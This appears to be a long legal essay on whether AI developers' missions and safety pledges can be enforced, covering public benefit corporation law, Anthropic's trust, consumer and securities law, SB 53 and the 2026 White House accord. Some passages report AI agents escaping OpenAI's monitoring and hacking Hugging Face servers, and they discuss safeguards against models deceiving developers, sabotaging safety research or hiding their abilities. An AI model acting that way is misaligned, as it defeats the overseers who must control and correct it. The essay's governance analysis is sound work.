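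The Unfair Competition Law also provides a financial penalty, which the memorandum lacks, of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication or each victim separately, which could produce a far larger sum. Bonta has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

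A court order to change those practices may matter more than the money. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it does business. If a judge ordered specific safeguards for testing, OpenAI could be held in contempt for ignoring them, whatever its directors believed about the mission.

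## Public benefit corporations and trusts: who may sue over a company's mission

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and only stockholders can sue over how its directors pursue the stated benefit. Because Anthropic has never been a charity, no attorney general supervises its mission the way the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit. Anthropic thought the corporate form too weak on its own, so it added a trust that chooses most of its directors.

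### The directors' duty to balance

Eight sections of the Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*, govern this type of company. A company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The benefit can be almost any good effect on people other than its stockholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

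The directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute does not set how much weight each should get. Under the statute, a director meets this duty if her decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself give her a conflict of interest, although it gives her a reason to prefer profit.

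This protection matters most when a bidder offers the stockholders a high price. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, who said Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. Gadinis may overstate the point, since Delaware law gives an ordinary board some freedom to reject a bid in favour of its own long-term plans. But once an ordinary board decides to sell control, the *Revlon* decision of 1986 requires it to seek the best price for the stockholders.

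In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the first time in a written decision that *Revlon*, which requires directors selling control of a company to seek the best price reasonably available, does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a student-loan company that was short of cash. A committee of its directors accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that let them raise their combined stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other stockholders sued, claiming the committee had not searched properly for a better deal. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that the court dismissed the suit under the statute's protection for directors. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was independent, and had not challenged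 how it weighed the company's public benefit or the interests of people affected by its conduct.

The court left open whether judges should review the directors' balancing more strictly when control of such a company changes hands. For now, the ruling helps a board that wants to turn down money for the sake of its mission, but it would help a board that neglected its mission for money almost as much, because the statute applies the same test to both.

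A stockholder who won might still recover nothing from the directors personally. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the statute, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the three interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for this purpose, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A judge could still order the board to change course. An AI developer that wanted a more binding mission could write into its certificate that neglecting the mission counts as disloyalty, which would expose its directors to paying damages themselves.

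### The minimum stake

To enforce the duty to balance, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need either 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

For an unlisted company worth $850 billion, 2 per cent is $17 billion, and very few investors have that much in one company. Even Anthropic's co-founders appear to fall short individually, according to figures reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each owns about 240 million shares, and 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company. Each co-founder therefore has roughly 1.4 per cent, so two of them would have to sue together to reach 2 per cent.

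Listing the same $850 billion company would cut the threshold for suing from $17 billion of stock to $2 million. The 2 per cent threshold would apply again only if the company's value fell below $100 million. Anthropic expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). At that value, investors with one 750,000th of the company could sue. Most pension funds that bought the stock would qualify, and smaller investors could pool their shares.

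Other obstacles would remain. A stockholder usually brings this kind of claim as a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, and must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision. A safety group that wanted to challenge a reckless release would therefore normally need to have bought its $2 million of stock before the directors approved the release. A listing also lets investors sue over the opposite complaint, that the company spends too much on safety.

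The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), an older version of the rule, provided that holders of the minimum stake "may maintain a derivative lawsuit". The current version bars anyone who owns less from bringing "any action" to enforce the balancing requirement, so they cannot avoid the threshold by calling the claim a personal one.

Members of the public have no claim unless they buy shares. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by a model might sue under ordinary liability law, but could not sue the directors for neglecting the company's mission. As with charities, limiting who can sue spares the company constant lawsuits. Otherwise one person might sue Anthropic for releasing a medical model too early, while another might sue because people died during the delay. Unlike with charities, however,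 no attorney general can sue over the mission on the public's behalf.

At least every two years, the company must tell its stockholders, but not the public, what objectives and standards the board has set for the public benefit and how well the company has met them. Publishing the statement and using an outside standard are optional. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year, goes beyond the legal minimum. It assesses progress towards five goals, one of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved, and ends with comments from the trust. But Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment, and the experts in Ortutay's article were worried about this kind of leeway.

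### Taking the mission out of the charter

The directors owe these duties only while the company remains a public benefit corporation, and stockholders can end that status by amending the certificate, without approval from a court or regulator. Delaware's statute used to require a two-thirds vote, a rule covered in an appendix to a guide from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021). The legislature removed that requirement in 2020, so the ordinary rule now applies. The board proposes an amendment, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the certificate requires a larger vote.

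A company could also keep its public benefit status and choose an easier mission. "Making AI tools widely available" would probably satisfy the statute, and almost any successful AI company could claim to achieve it. OpenAI's own arrangements require its company to get the nonprofit's written approval for such a change, but the general law does not.

At least one AI developer has dropped its benefit corporation status. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024. Musk had also filed his first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission by May 2024.

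Anthropic's plan for its listing would give the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the general stockholder vote. Under the ordinary rule, they could approve an amendment without any outside investor's support. The board would still have to propose it, and the trust elects most of the board.

### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains why the company created the trust. Stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, all of which pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests. Customers and workers can bargain with a company, but the general public cannot, even though it may suffer much of the harm if advanced AI goes wrong, a problem Anthropic compared to factory pollution. Anthropic concluded that public benefit status permits directors to consider the public but gives them little incentive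 to do so. The trust is supposed to provide that incentive by having people with no financial interest in the company choose most of the directors.

The trust has five seats, and its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the original five, of whom only the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah remained in October 2026. The other trustees then were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. None of the four made his name in AI safety research, as the original trustee Paul Christiano had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, says the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

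The trustees' power comes from a single share of a special class. Anthropic's filing describes five classes of common stock, which divide financial and voting rights in unusual ways.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, up to 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
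| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust has a majority on the board only if its trustees fill the seats it controls. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes a board of seven seats before the listing. Common stockholders elected two directors (Dario and Daniela Amodei), preferred stockholders elected one, and the trust could elect four. But one of the trust's seats had been vacant since May, which left three directors on each side, and the certificate lets the chief executive break a tie.

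The S-1 denies trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They receive advance notice of certain major actions, which loops says include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. It can try to do so by replacing the directors it elects if they disagree.

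The right to elect directors is the part of this design that a court could enforce most easily. If Anthropic refused to seat someone the trust had elected, the trust could go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, because any stockholder, even one with a single share, can ask that court to decide who the valid directors are. The judge would not have to assess AI risk. But the trust could not use its share to sue the directors for neglecting the mission. That requires 2 per cent of the company or $2 million of stock, and one share without economic rights falls far short of either. The OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 per cent of OpenAI's company, would meet the requirement.

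### Who can overrule the trustees

The trustees, too, have a duty: they must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic balances the three interests responsibly. But they run a purpose trust, which serves a goal and has no beneficiaries who could sue them. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company can enforce the agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Both might sue trustees who interfered too much, but they have much less reason to sue trustees who do nothing, which is what the public would worry about. The agreement could have addressed this by naming an outside enforcer, such as a university or a safety institute.

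A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the provisions that allow this "failsafe" and expected that the trustees would agree to most amendments. The forum post argued that investors might therefore be able to override the trust whenever they wanted, and that outsiders could not judge this without knowing the size of the supermajority. In early October 2026, loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation, concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement, and called on Anthropic to publish the agreement.

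Anthropic did so later that month. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement among the 33 exhibits to the S-1. The complaint about secrecy was fair for the trust's first three years, when people could verify little of Anthropic's account of its most important safeguard, but it no longer applies to the agreement itself.

The complaint that the trust can be overridden still applies, but to different people. Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes. According to the filing, public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Two of the co-founders are the chief executive and the president, so the trust's power partly depends on the people it is supposed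 to hold to account.

Some kind of override is still reasonable, because without one, five people who choose their own successors would permanently control the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, and nobody could correct them if they were incompetent or acted in bad faith. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said that designs like this are rarely right at the first attempt. It planned for the required supermajorities to rise as the trust's power grew. Employees are a better choice than outside investors to hold the override if they joined because of the mission, but many also own stock and would lose money if the trust held back a profitable model.

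The balance of power would change as the founders leave. Their special share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that owns it for 90 days, but the trust's share does not expire. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The filing also covers the possibility that someone who doesn't support the mission ends up with the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the certificate's public benefit provisions, KSL reports, though a court would give them the same generous protection.

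### A model that the directors could release or delay

These arrangements are better at permitting directors to put the mission first than at compelling them to. Suppose Anthropic is a listed company and its safety staff report that a new model could help people make biological weapons. Fixing the problem would take six months and cost $20 billion in lost sales.

Investors could sue the directors for delaying the release, but a court would probably dismiss the case if the directors had read the report and had no conflict of interest. The investors also could not vote the directors out, because the trust and the co-founders together control every seat on the board.

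If the directors release the model anyway, the same statute protects them. An investor with $2 million of stock could sue, but would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have approved the release. The directors could answer that competitors were about to sell similar models and that sales pay for safety research, a connection Anthropic made when it announced the trust. Even a judge who did not believe them could find that their decision was within the range the law allows.

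The trustees would have a better chance than the investor of stopping the release. They could replace the directors they had elected with others who would withdraw the model, without having to prove to a judge that anyone had broken the law. They would have to act before the model caused harm, and the co-founders and employees would have to let the decision stand. If the trustees waited, outsiders worried about the model could not ask a court to make the trustees act.

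## How public safety commitments acquire legal force

Someone with no rights over an AI company's mission may still want to hold the company to a specific promise. Suppose a developer writes on its website that an outside laboratory will test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and then releases an untested one. Even though the promise was definite and the breach is obvious, whether anyone can sue the company depends mostly on what other people did because of the promise and on whether a statute requires the company to keep it.

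### Why a pledge is rarely a contract

A public promise can become a contract if readers must do something in return. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the seller of a flu remedy had advertised £100 to any customer who caught flu after using it as directed, and had put £1,000 in a bank to show that it was serious. An English court made the company pay a woman who fell ill after following the directions. Safety pledges don't require readers to do anything, so they don't become contracts in this way.

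US courts are also reluctant to treat statements of company policy as offers. After the September 11 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, although its website's privacy policy suggested it would not share them this way. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines* (2004), a federal court dismissed the passengers' contract claim, partly because broad statements of policy do not generally create contracts.

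Other areas of law can give a promise legal force even when it is not a contract, or when the injured person did not sign one.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | A person who acted on the promise | A clear promise that the company should have expected people to act on, and a loss from doing so | Compensation |
| Contract | The customer or government that signed | A breach of the agreed terms | Damages, or an end to the contract |
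| False Claims Act | The federal government or a whistleblower | A knowingly false claim for payment, about something that mattered to the government | Three times the government's loss, plus penalties |
| Deceptive-practice law | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in some states, consumers | A statement likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them | An order to stop; sometimes money |
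| Securities law | Investors or the SEC | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Damages or penalties |
| Framework statute | In California, the attorney general | A failure to publish or follow a safety framework, or a false statement about it | A civil penalty |

### People who acted on the promise

Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, courts can enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably acted on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working on an election campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging court records about a rival candidate after they promised not to name him. Two newspapers named him anyway, and he lost his job the same day. Minnesota's highest court decided the promise was not a contract, but eventually let him keep $200,000 in damages because he had relied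 on it.

An AI researcher might have a similar claim if she turned down a better-paid job because a developer had promised to pause dangerous training. A court would probably award her the lost pay and let the training continue. A member of the public who only felt reassured by the promise would have no claim.

Even employees cannot always hold a company to an open-ended promise. In 1986 Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other work if their jobs disappeared, and would keep this policy unless a change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy about six years later. The California Supreme Court allowed this in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), because the company had kept the policy for a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice and took away no benefits employees had already earned.

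### Customers and governments

A signed contract avoids most of these difficulties for the parties, but other people can rarely enforce it unless the parties meant to give them that right. Developers also tend to reserve the right to change their standard terms, so a customer that wants a safety promise to last has to negotiate for it. Governments have more bargaining power than most customers, as California showed when it negotiated its memorandum with OpenAI. But a government may want fewer restrictions on a model, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

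Selling to the federal government exposes a company to the False Claims Act, which lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. In 2022, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former cybersecurity manager's claim that it had misled agencies about how well it met their security requirements. An engineer at an AI company could bring a similar case if a federal contract required certain safety tests and the company billed the government after falsely reporting that it had done them. The engineer would not need to have suffered any personal loss, which makes this one of the few routes open to an insider whose only complaint is that the company is being unsafe.

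### Statements that mislead customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive, and it has long used section 5 against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Private citizens cannot sue under section 5. A first case often ends in an order without a fine, but a company that breaks the order can face a large penalty. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

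A false statement of fact is easier to challenge than a broken promise. If a company says an outside laboratory tested its model and no laboratory did, the statement is misleading. A promise to have every model tested may have been honest when the company wrote it, but it becomes misleading if the company stops testing and leaves the promise on its website.

The FTC has also restricted how companies may change their promises. Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons for children, promised not to rent out its customers' details, rented them out anyway and then rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC charged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information that customers had given under the old one. The company gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The case would be hard to extend to a safety framework because Gateway's customers had handed over something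 of value in return for the original promise, while most people who bear the risks of an AI model have given nothing in return for the developer's commitments.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and the First Amendment is not a complete defence to them. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was contributing to a political debate, but the California Supreme Court treated the statements as commercial speech because the company was making factual claims about its own business to potential buyers. Nike settled for $1.5 million. In 2004 California's voters changed the law to require that private plaintiffs have lost money or property. Someone who paid for a chatbot because of a false safety claim might still be able to sue, but could recover little more than the subscription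 price.

An attorney general can use such statements in a lawsuit, as California did against OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, although for weeks it had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from that company. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a private class action over the same attack that relies on a California statute about unauthorised access to computers. Such a claim does not depend on whether anyone believed OpenAI's assurances.

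### Statements that mislead investors

Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, an investor must show that the company misled her knowingly or recklessly and that she lost money when the truth came out. Someone who buys shares in a public offering does not have to prove intent if the registration statement (Form S-1) contains a serious error. Anthropic's safety statements in its S-1 therefore carry more legal risk than the same statements on its website.

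General statements of principle rarely support a legal claim. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics code, and shareholders sued because the company had advertised its high standards. The Ninth Circuit rejected the suit in 2017, reasoning that an ethics code sets out aspirations and does not guarantee that everyone meets them. Courts would probably treat a safety framework that mostly says what a company "aims" to do the same way.

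Risk warnings also protect companies. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned about security flaws in general without disclosing one it had already found. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer that calls loss of control a future risk after losing control of several models could face a similar suit.

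These cases protect investors' money, which limits their use for safety. If a company breaks a safety promise and its share price rises, its shareholders have no loss to recover.

### California's SB 53

A statute can require a company to keep a promise even if nobody relied on it or lost money. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has done this since January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

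The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The statute addresses catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself, so it would comply even if it wrote lax thresholds, as long as it kept to them.

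Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach. The companies have most of the technical expertise, and detailed rules could lock in ineffective methods while AI is changing quickly. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their practices but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check. By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how outsiders were involved in them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

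A large developer is liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or report what the statute requires, makes a false statement about its risks or compliance, or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so a single penalty would hardly affect it. The attorney general could try to count each release or each false statement as a separate violation.

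Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The statute lets employees who work on these risks sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a violation, but legislators removed contractors from this protection. Someone who lost money because of a breach might try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs rely on violations of other statutes. It is unclear whether courts would accept this, since legislators left enforcement to one official. SB 53 has no provision for stopping a release, so an attorney general who wanted a court order would have to use another law, as Rob Bonta did in November.

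He also needs staff who can tell when a company has failed to follow a technical document. Bonta was building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two more statutes that should eventually help. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029.

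Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Most of the statute's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and breaking into another company's servers need not cause any of these. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it the month after the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

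### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. For models with high cyber risk, the framework requires safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

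OpenAI answered that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Its internal experts had concluded, partly from indirect tests, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, read the documents and thought they were clear.

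How much OpenAI's explanation would help depends on the charge. Under SB 53, a misleading statement about compliance is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The statute has no such exception for breaking the framework. If Bonta accused OpenAI of skipping required safeguards, a judge would therefore have to decide what the framework meant. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they tend to read penalty laws narrowly, which would help it. Both tendencies are relevant to SB 53, because the state punishes a company for breaking a rule that the company wrote.

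OpenAI's attempt to clarify the rule could have caused a separate problem. OpenAI was free to put the clarification in a safety report if it only explained the existing rule, but if it materially narrowed the rule, OpenAI had to publish a revised framework and justify the change within 30 days.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or court ruling appears to have followed, so other developers still do not know whether ambiguous wording protects them. The strongest argument against excusing ambiguous wording is that a company that benefits from its own vague drafting has little reason to write clearly.

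### Anthropic's revision and the power to withdraw

SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, but the law gives the state no power to stop such a change. A developer can revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The reasons do not have to be good, and it would probably be enough to say that competitors have no such rule.

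A company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the change, so it could weaken the framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms on 10 March and tell the public on 30 March. The attorney general could argue that the old terms applied until the company published the new ones, since SB 53 requires compliance with a framework that the public can read. That interpretation fits the statute's purpose, but the text does not settle it.

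SB 53 may not have covered Anthropic's promise. In December 2025 the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the statute's requirements, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can use this arrangement to keep its ambitious promises out of the document that binds it. The attorney general could argue that the scaling policy is also a framework under the statute, which defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. If he won, some companies might publish less.

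The other legal routes would not have stopped the revision either. Anthropic announced the change, so it did not mislead customers or investors about its current policy. An employee who had joined because of the promise to pause could claim reliance, but it had stood for more than two years, and *Asmus* suggests that a company can end such a policy after a reasonable time.

Companies need some freedom to revise their frameworks. Anthropic found that its early thresholds did not work as expected, and a law that froze each framework would encourage developers to promise very little in the first version. A legislature could instead slow changes that weaken a framework, for example by requiring 60 days' notice and applying the old terms to any model already in training. Employees, customers and officials could then object before the company released anything under the weaker rules.

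### New York and the European Union

Several governments have adopted rules like California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, compares SB 53 with statutes in New York and Illinois. Legislators revised New York's RAISE Act to closely resemble SB 53 before it was final, and it takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a different approach.

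| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Large developers must publish and follow a framework | Similar to California's | Signing is optional, but the AI Act applies anyway |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the financial regulator | European Commission |
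| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | For breaching the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| If the company weakens its framework | It must publish its reasons within 30 days | Similar to California's | Its duty to reduce systemic risks stays the same |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole EU code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that signed the safety chapter must write a framework, give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy and explain each change. Breaching the code is not in itself an offence, but the AI Act separately requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they have done so by following the code or, as Meta must, by other means.

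Withdrawing a commitment therefore achieves less in Europe. If a developer deleted a promise to pause training, the Commission could still ask whether its remaining safeguards were adequate under the AI Act. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If a company offers safety measures during formal talks about a systemic risk, Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission make the offer legally binding by decision. The company could not then release itself by editing its framework. The weakness is that the Commission has a lot of discretion over what counts as "adequate", whereas a court applying SB 53 can at least start from the company's own words.

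### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

Pledges not backed by statute have been the main form of AI governance in the United States. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how well the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and answered each one for every company from documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

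The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company might protect its model weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them. The study also cannot show whether the leading companies did anything because of their pledge, since OpenAI might have tested its models without one. Its clearest finding is that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its word, which would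 be a problem for anyone hoping to sue even if the commitments were legally binding.

Wang and colleagues recommended making commitments more precise, tailoring them to each type of company, and giving the public a way to check them. The next White House agreement reflected little of this advice at first.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI.) The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment and give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside evaluators are to check these controls, and an independent board committee is to review reports on them.

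President Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding". In Austin's terms, it is positive morality because only opinion enforces it. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the document sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. The presidential adviser David Sacks said that existing law would punish companies that neglected security, but safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency, because an auditor who reports only to the company's leaders cannot make them act.

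Two months later, on 3 December, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to more definite terms. They would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Although the commitments are still voluntary, anyone will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, which they could not do with a promise to have "robust" controls.

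The FTC could treat some breaches as deception. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, when the auditor had tested nothing, the FTC would have an ordinary deception case. If the company missed the accord's deadline and admitted it, the FTC would struggle to show that anyone was misled. A company that signed the accord with no plan to hire an auditor falls between these cases. Its signature was misleading from the start, but the FTC would probably need internal documents to prove this. It would also have to show that the accord mattered to people choosing an AI product.

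The FTC's commissioners might not want to bring such a case. Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Since *Slaughter*, he can also dismiss the commissioners at will. State attorneys general do not answer to him and could make much the same claim under their own laws.

### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

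The FTC was already investigating the two companies. Reports of a wider inquiry into OpenAI and other developers appeared the day after the accord (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, in an investigation that had begun in the summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

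Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic expected it might face significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The inquiries make it harder to argue that the FTC will leave AI safety alone under this president. They do not show that the FTC would enforce the accord, because it began investigating before the companies signed. Anthropic had also been in open conflict with the administration for most of the year, so the company's critics and supporters may disagree about why the FTC chose it.

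A subpoena is not an accusation of breaking the law. If the FTC found that either company had misled its customers, the most likely result would be a settlement, and its terms could matter more than any fine. The FTC's orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments. An order could require a developer to follow the safety practices it advertises, and the developer would need the FTC's agreement or a court ruling to change the order.

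## Enforcement where no court can compel obedience

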